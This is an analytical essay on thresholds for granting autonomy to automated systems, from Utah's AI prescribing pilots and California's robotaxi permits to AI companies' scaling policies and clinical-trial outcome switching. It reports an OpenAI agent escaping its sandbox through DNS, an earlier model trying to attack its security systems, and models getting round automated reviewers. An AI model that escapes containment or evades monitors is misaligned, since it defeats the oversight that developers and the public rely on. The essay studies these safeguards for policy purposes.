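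The evidence is also limited because the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. It classed the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to mislead the software. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, so the results provide no evidence of how the software performs without supervision.

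### Criticism of the pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, having learned of the agreement only after the pilot started. It objected that a prescription renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that people can otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. In reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that doctors still reviewed every renewal in phase one. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot immediately, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases, when the software would act first.

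The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warned that a vendor may substantially change a tool after adoption without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after doctors judged some escalations overcautious. That might help patients, but the evidence from the doctors' earlier reviews would be about a different version.

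Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal law, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah's conditions, which are much looser than those for the eye test, may therefore be the main ones that apply.

### Is a count of reviewed cases a threshold?

Doctronic's contract lets its software begin to act alone after doctors have reviewed 250 patients' cases, but it doesn't specify what findings would prevent this. The requirement is not an evidence threshold, because doctors could disagree with the software about 100 of those patients and the company would still have completed the required number of reviews.

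The Office can also add safeguards, demand a plan to fix a problem, or end the agreement at any time for any reason. It has published results that did not reflect especially well on Doctronic. These powers may protect patients well, but they depend on officials deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results.

In the state's defence, nobody had run such a programme before, and doctors often disagree. A limit of 98% chosen without data might have rejected useful software because one doctor orders more blood tests than another. But the state could have set a limit on serious errors without knowing how often doctors normally disagree. For example, it could have kept the pilot in phase one if an independent doctor found that any of the 250 renewals would probably have caused serious harm.

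Utah's newer pilots permit more. In September 2026 the state let Nolla Health start a programme in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and review the next 500 patients' prescriptions afterwards, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). After that, they check a weekly sample. These counts are less than half of Doctronic's in the first phase and half in the second, although Nolla's system starts treatment instead of continuing it. However, the drugs are lower in risk, and the software can select only from preapproved treatments. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use, but that figure came with no pass mark for the pilot. Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots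 (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which could address the complaint that companies evaluate their own systems.

### Driverless permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants autonomy to cars and heavy trucks in stages. Under rules finalised in spring 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks, which California had previously barred, must complete 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Trucks must drive 200,000 of their one million total miles in California, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).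 The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

Fifty thousand miles is very little driving for a fleet. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars would cover it in 20 hours. In spring 2026, Waymo was covering that distance about every two hours.

Counting crashes over 50,000 miles is also not enough to tell a good driver from a fairly bad one. The independent study of Waymo found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have no crashes in 50,000 miles about 82% of the time, and a car that crashed five times as often would have none 36% of the time. For deaths, 50,000 miles is less than a five-thousandth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

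The mileage requirement makes more sense as a minimum amount of experience. Fifty thousand miles will expose common problems, such as trouble with roadworks or repeated hard braking, and give the manufacturer material for its safety case. The DMV then uses that case to judge whether the car is safe enough.

California's rules are stricter about changes. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days the cars operate, and Covington warns that a modification brings further mileage requirements. A change control plan instead lists the changes that don't need permission.

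### How Cruise lost its permits

In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had California permits for driverless testing and for service to the public, and its cars had driven several million miles without a driver. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

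On 24 October the DMV suspended both driverless permits, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, and had failed to point out the dragging.

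The DMV had moved Cruise down to the first stage, where it could still test with safety drivers. The company soon paused its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to correct the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

This failure had not appeared in several million miles of driving because it required an unusual sequence of events. Once it happened, waiting for a statistically reliable rate would have made no sense, since every car with the same software might respond in the same way. The DMV could act on an accident that no one had listed in advance because it had a broad power to suspend permits, but neither the company nor the public can predict when a regulator will use such a power. Three weeks passed between the accident and the suspension, and the dispute was partly about whether the regulator had received the facts it needed.

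Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company whose driverless car commits a traffic offence. The company then has three days to tell the DMV, or one day if the offence is serious, according to Particle News' *California lets police ticket driverless cars, clears testing for autonomous trucks*. Repeated or serious violations can lead to suspension or to limits on routes or fleet size. The notices give the DMV a steadier source of evidence that does not originate with the company.

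### Performance bars, case counts and mileage

The clean-trial formula makes it possible to compare these conditions. For each condition, the table shows what barely meeting it would rule out and what a perfect record over the same amount of testing would rule out. The figures are at 95% confidence, except the eye test's 75%, which is at 97.5%.

| Condition | Result that blocks the next step | What a bare pass rules out | What a perfect record would rule out |
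|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: sensitivity test in 198 diseased patients | 160 or fewer cases found | Sensitivity below 75% | Sensitivity below 98.5% |
| Legion: over 98% agreement on 250 requests | Five disagreements | Disagreement above about 3.6% | Disagreement above 1.2% |
| Doctronic: 250 reviewed patients | None stated | Nothing | Serious errors in more than 1.2% of patients |
| California: 50,000 miles at one stage | No crash limit in the mileage figure | Nothing | More than 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate |

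A performance bar is the strongest of these conditions because the system can fail it. It also needs a minimum number of cases, or a system could pass after a few lucky ones. Legion's agreement has both, though its 98% bar is only as informative as the doctors' reviews. The eye test had the better measure because independent graders worked from better images than the software did.

A required number of cases should also count only those that test the permission. The eye trial enrolled 900 people, but the evidence on missed disease came from only 198 of them, even after the planners recruited higher-risk patients to find enough. Doctronic's 250 patients might include only about 65 whose requests a doctor would not simply renew. Test miles on an empty road show little about how a car handles a pedestrian who has fallen in front of it. If a company tries out an AI code reviewer on 1,000 changes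 and ten of them contain a serious fault, it has ten cases for measuring how often the reviewer catches one.

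## AI companies' scaling policies: what their thresholds permit and restrict

Regulators set conditions for the eye test, the prescription software and the driverless cars to decide whether a system could do one job alone. The companies that develop the most capable AI models also publish thresholds in advance, in their scaling policies, but they use them mainly to decide when a model could do enough harm to need stronger safeguards.

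### From test to decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains four thresholds, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. A new model crosses the lower of these two if Anthropic's specialists test it and find that it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of biological weapon. The company then applies several safeguards. Classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) block dangerous material, and only trusted users get exemptions. The company also rewards outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and it uses security measures to make the model harder to steal.

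The specialists then assess the remaining risk in a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, but the policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

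For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones | Make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
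| A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Extend the safeguards to more uses, study the worst threats and brief policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in risk reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
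| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour and get outside review of risk reports | Make a strong argument that state-backed attackers and the company's own staff cannot use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

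Anthropic expects to follow its own plan whatever other companies do, but it won't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It has made some further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

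That argument is reasonable, but it means the most demanding standards are not binding. The industry recommendations describe a result that a developer should demonstrate, whereas Anthropic's plan mostly lists work it will do. The company could finish its security projects and log everything, and still have a model that a foreign government could steal. Anthropic does expect to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it.

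The policy is also firmer about safeguards than about tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Specialists could therefore disagree in good faith about whether "significantly help" applies to the same results.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

The threshold for automated research has the most precise definition of the four. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate.

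The policy explains the doubling with an example. In a normal year, suppose developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as productive. Together these give a ninefold gain. Double the rate means making two years' progress in one, and since each year multiplies the total by nine, the result is 9 × 9 = 81. If G is the gain in a year, the pace compared with normal is

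ln(G) / ln(9).

By this formula, an 18-fold gain is 1.3 times the normal pace and a 40-fold gain is 1.7 times, so neither doubles the pace.

The definition is harder to meet than it looks if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to bring the total gain to 81-fold, which takes three years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the year's gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, or 1.5 times the normal pace, and Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve even less, because extra input doesn't necessarily produce proportional progress.

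Measuring the pace takes judgement. Anthropic has to compare it with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, not just more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. People could dispute each of these judgements after seeing the figures.

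However, the policy makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect, because Anthropic can either "observe or expect" the doubling. In November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Acting on an expectation is sensible when it leads to stronger safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for a permission threshold. A developer's expectation that a coding agent will be reliable next year doesn't justify letting it merge code alone now.

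### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

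A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that its next model, Astra, was at this level. From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). So the company strengthened its safeguards while the evidence was incomplete, which is the right default for a capability threshold.

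OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts set it against a well-protected browser, it built an attack that took over commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

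That is strong evidence of capability, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. It then concluded that they were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Its evidence included three comparisons with the earlier model:

- In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
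- In simulated tasks that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
- When an automated reviewer blocked an action, Astra was consistently more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect the decision, and in one set of tests it never tried to get round it.

These are large improvements, but the framework sets no passing score for any of them, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a refusal rate of 85% instead of 91.5% would have delayed the release. At 91.5%, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time, if the attempts were independent. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

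The results with no failures should also be reported with a sample size. A few dozen tests are enough to show that Astra is better than a model that misbehaves 56% of the time, but showing with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests would take 2,995 tests without a failure.

Crossing the threshold reduced how freely Astra could act, and its ability to work without human guidance was a reason to add human review. A monitoring system can stop a task when it detects possible unauthorised activity by the model, and users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may then have to review the action before the task continues. In other companies' software that calls the model directly, the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

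OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company considered the original, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes an exception, similar to Anthropic's argument about competitors, that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

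OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, is closer to conventional risk management. Under it, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If a developer published such estimates along with the maximum it would accept, it would have a firmer standard than "sufficiently minimised".

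### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching a "critical capability level". Its internal safety councils then review and approve a response plan, according to the comparison in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It already did this before publicly releasing models with dangerous capabilities. Because the review happens before staff start using the model, it can prevent a bad decision rather than only reveal it afterwards.

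xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, is unusual in having published a number that a model had to meet before release. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state as true. The rule was clear, and outsiders could check it by running the test. But a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed, so it was close to a bar that nothing fails.

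### Why release is different from autonomy

These thresholds mostly determine when a model needs more safeguards. None of Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's two levels specifies a finding that would justify letting a model act with less human approval. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared several companies' policies and listed their common elements. The list included conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and rules for oversight and updates, but no conditions for granting more autonomy.

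A capability threshold permits a company to release a model that stays below it or has the required safeguards. Release determines who may use the model, but not how much it may do without asking them. After OpenAI released Astra, for example, one customer could approve every command while another could let it work for hours.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold is more relevant to autonomy, because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. A model meets the threshold partly because people rely on the model heavily and have given it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where models could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. The company can therefore cross the threshold by granting its models more autonomy. Under its plan, Anthropic would then describe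 the risks in its next report, but the models would not have to pass a test before getting the access.

The newest proposals also focus on capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would have to add safeguards before each increase in capability. Such an agreement could slow the most dangerous developments, but a company would still have to decide separately what its existing models may do on their own.

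The scaling policies were not written to answer that question and don't answer it, so the company with the coding agent can't take its permission threshold from them. The closest precedents for that threshold are the rules that AI companies apply to their own staff and training runs.

### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A safety review has to cover both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

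OpenAI's rules come closest to granting a model autonomy when it moves from research to staff use. During research, the model works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits its access. Once staff can use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages, source code and some of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

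Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. A model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning, for example, is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of staff using Codex to measure how the new model tends to behave. After the move, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, and staff who use Codex normally have to leave on an automatic check that refers risky actions back to them. The company can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

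OpenAI's public account includes several parts of a permission threshold: a stated permission, a test, a judge and a consequence of failing. Its main omission is the result that counts as a pass. OpenAI could state one without revealing much about its tests, for example 3,000 replayed sessions with no attempt to get around a restriction.

An earlier case shows that the tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. A limited number of staff were using it when it began to fail in ways the tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions. OpenAI was right to pause access, even though the model had passed the tests that existed when staff started using it.

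Reviews before release sometimes delay a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit governance, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. He added that the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays. A committee can delay a release without a published threshold, but then developers can't know in advance what evidence will satisfy it.

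### Safety cases and reports on autonomous research

OpenAI is also working on rules for deciding whether to continue training a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its attempts. These training runs involve many actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run with a leading model.

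Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, and it was still writing a framework to formalise them.

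A safety case would suit decisions about autonomy because it covers only a stated use. In a safety case for the coding agent, the company could argue that the agent should be allowed to merge low-risk changes in one repository without approval, and this argument would not automatically extend to changes to the login system. But unless the company had stated beforehand which findings would defeat the argument, it could keep rewriting the argument until somebody accepted it.

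Anthropic's scaling policy requires its public risk reports to cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if it hasn't released that model. The company may redact sensitive details. This requirement is one of the few places where a scaling policy refers directly to autonomy.

However, the duty comes after the decision. A report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. If a model started autonomous research just after that date, nearly seven months could pass before a regular report covered it. A faster rule should usually apply, which gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Even under this rule, the model may already be doing the research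 when the analysis is published.

The policy also requires Anthropic to review its decisions to use such models between reports and discuss whether they still appear reasonable. This review could expose mistakes and make staff more careful next time. To turn the duty into a permission threshold, Anthropic would have to define "large-scale" and specify which results a model must achieve before the research starts.

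### What ended OpenAI's September pause

During training on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its restrictions. While working on a research question, it used the system that translates internet names into addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

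OpenAI already had a rule for stopping in such cases. In August it had announced that its monitoring would page staff about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The September alert was presumably one of these, in which case staff were about two hours late. The rule rightly put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, but OpenAI had no reliable way to enforce it.

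OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When it announced the pause on 25 September, it stated its conditions for resuming in general terms. It would restart work once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had done more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the protections. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned a fresh run with improvements to the model's behaviour.

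日本時事新聞 reports that the pause ended after OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking for such connections. OpenAI also now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models also stop if that system fails, so a fault like September's should no longer let a run continue.

OpenAI stated conditions before it resumed, but it first published them several days into the pause, and they described work to be done without specifying what it had to achieve. It was similarly unspecific in August, when it held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment". It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, without having named a score that the evidence had to reach.

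Some vagueness was unavoidable, because OpenAI couldn't have written a test for this gap before it knew the gap existed. But it could have prepared a general rule for ending any pause after an escape. For example, training could stay paused until OpenAI's strongest models had spent a week attacking the repaired environment and none had got out. OpenAI now uses its strongest models to attack its research environment continuously, so it could apply such a rule next time.

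## Changing a threshold after evidence has begun to arrive

People who set a threshold in advance may later discover that the test measures the wrong thing or, as OpenAI did in September, that the danger comes from a source nobody had considered. Keeping a bad threshold on principle would be foolish. But people who can change a threshold may also do so because they dislike the result, and outsiders often can't tell why they changed it. Medical researchers have argued about this for decades and have some evidence of how much it matters.

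### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial's primary outcome is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within five years. Researchers also measure many other things, so a team that picks its primary outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever looks best. In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers can state the primary outcome before they have results.

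*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

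One explanation is that researchers could no longer choose a favorable primary outcome after seeing their results. The later trials offer some support for this, because 12 of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57% before 2000.

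But choosing outcomes can't account for all the earlier successes. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one measure, so a team would need about 33 independent measures to have a 57% chance of at least one such result. Some of the drugs plainly worked. Death is a hard outcome to redefine, and a trial that ended in 1981 found that propranolol, a beta blocker, cut deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter.

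It was also harder to show a benefit in later trials, because many patients were already taking statins and other effective drugs, which left less for a new treatment to improve, and researchers had probably tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against two other explanations. The later trials compared drugs with placebo about as often as the earlier ones, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of success. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

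### Outcomes that change between the plan and the paper

Registration lets other people catch researchers who switch outcomes, but it doesn't prevent switching. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its earlier protocol or register entry. They accepted changes that the paper declared, but still found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about in 58 of the 67 trials. On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new.

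Each of those additions gives the drug another chance to appear to work. With one planned outcome and five new ones, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of looking significantly better on at least one, if the outcomes are independent. Outcomes tend to move together, so the true figure is usually lower, but it is still well above the 2.5% chance for a single outcome.

The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and two of the five journals published none. Editors at one journal objected that people who mechanically compare a trial with early protocols and register entries could misjudge it. Their objection was reasonable, since a register entry can be out of date and a discrepancy doesn't prove bad faith. But researchers with a good reason for a change could have given it in a sentence.

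### Aducanumab: a new standard for a finished trial

Changes can also happen openly. The drug company Biogen ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, to find out whether its antibody aducanumab slowed Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped both for futility after a planned interim analysis. In October it announced different results from a larger dataset, which included data that had come in after the cut-off for that analysis. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 2% more in ENGAGE.

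Biogen argued that more patients in EMERGE had received the full dose for long enough, partly because of a change to the dosing rules during the trials. This may be true, but Biogen offered the explanation after it knew which trial had succeeded. The FDA usually expects two successful trials. If each trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is one in 1,600. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%, roughly 80 times as high.

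In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against accepting the EMERGE trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Officials had said at the advisers' meeting that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on this basis for approval.

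The law already allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on indirect measures such as amyloid clearance, and in 2022 a trial of another amyloid-clearing antibody, lecanemab, found slower decline. But the agency chose this route for aducanumab after the drug had failed to qualify by the usual one. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, before completing the further trial that the FDA had required to confirm a benefit.

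### What makes an amendment legitimate

Suppose the coding agent makes 50 changes a week in a ten-week trial, and the company will grant the permission if engineers revert at most 3% of them. An agent with a true revert rate of 4% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the team decides before the trial to leave out a holiday week, the chance is about 14%. If the team can instead look at the results and discard the worst week as unrepresentative, the chance rises to about 30%, because the team is choosing which week to leave out after seeing the reverts.

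An amendment to a threshold should come from people who haven't seen the results. It needs a date that outsiders can check, because otherwise they have to take the team's word for the order of events. It also needs a stated reason, so that others can judge whether that reason would have been equally good if the results had gone the other way.

Finally, the amendment should apply only to later decisions. People look much harder for flaws in a disappointing result than in a welcome one. If the agent had passed, nobody would have asked whether the holiday week was typical. So even true explanations bias the results if teams look for them only after failures. The company can exclude holiday weeks from its next trial, but this trial still counts as a failure.

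*Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of an antiviral drug in which researchers properly amended their plan under pressure. They had planned to compare patients' condition on day 15, but in March 2020 evidence was growing that the illness often lasted longer than expected. Statisticians who had seen neither the outcomes nor who was getting the drug proposed using the time to recovery instead, when only 72 of the eventual 1,062 patients had enrolled. The researchers kept the original measure as a secondary outcome and reported both. The drug did better than placebo on each, so readers could see that the change hadn't produced the favorable result.

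### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic has amended its scaling policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023, and the changelog describes each revision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. These rules don't restrict amendments by people who have seen test results or delay an amendment's effect on a decision that is already under way.

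Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and spread without human help, an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to further tests and faster preparation. It explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out the threats, and now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't require the stronger safeguards. It had not reported any model reaching the threshold, so the revision looks more like a change of mind about the danger than an attempt to avoid a result, though it did remove the automatic requirement for stronger safeguards.

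The same revision replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because missing evidence now counts against the model, but outsiders no longer know which result would lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

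Anthropic made two changes in spring 2025 that are harder to defend. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its third level, ASL-3, to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a foreign state. The earlier standard had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days after this change.

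Both reasons may be sound. On insiders, Anthropic argued that the main biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. But the company made both changes when it was close to having to comply. Its argument about insiders would have been far more convincing a year earlier.

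### The end of the unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an accompanying post.

The company had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competition and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The post cites a RAND report that called the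 highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason to improve the tests, but a weak reason to drop the pause. The commitment had worked under that uncertainty at least once. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards even when it was unsure. It also credits the old policy with making it build better classifiers, and says the ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost.

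The argument about competitors and government is stronger, but it wasn't new. Anthropic writes that in 2023 it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. The 2024 version of the policy had an exception that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 the company conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while reckless ones carried on, "has not yet arisen". It removed the general rule when it could have kept it and used the exception if that situation arose.

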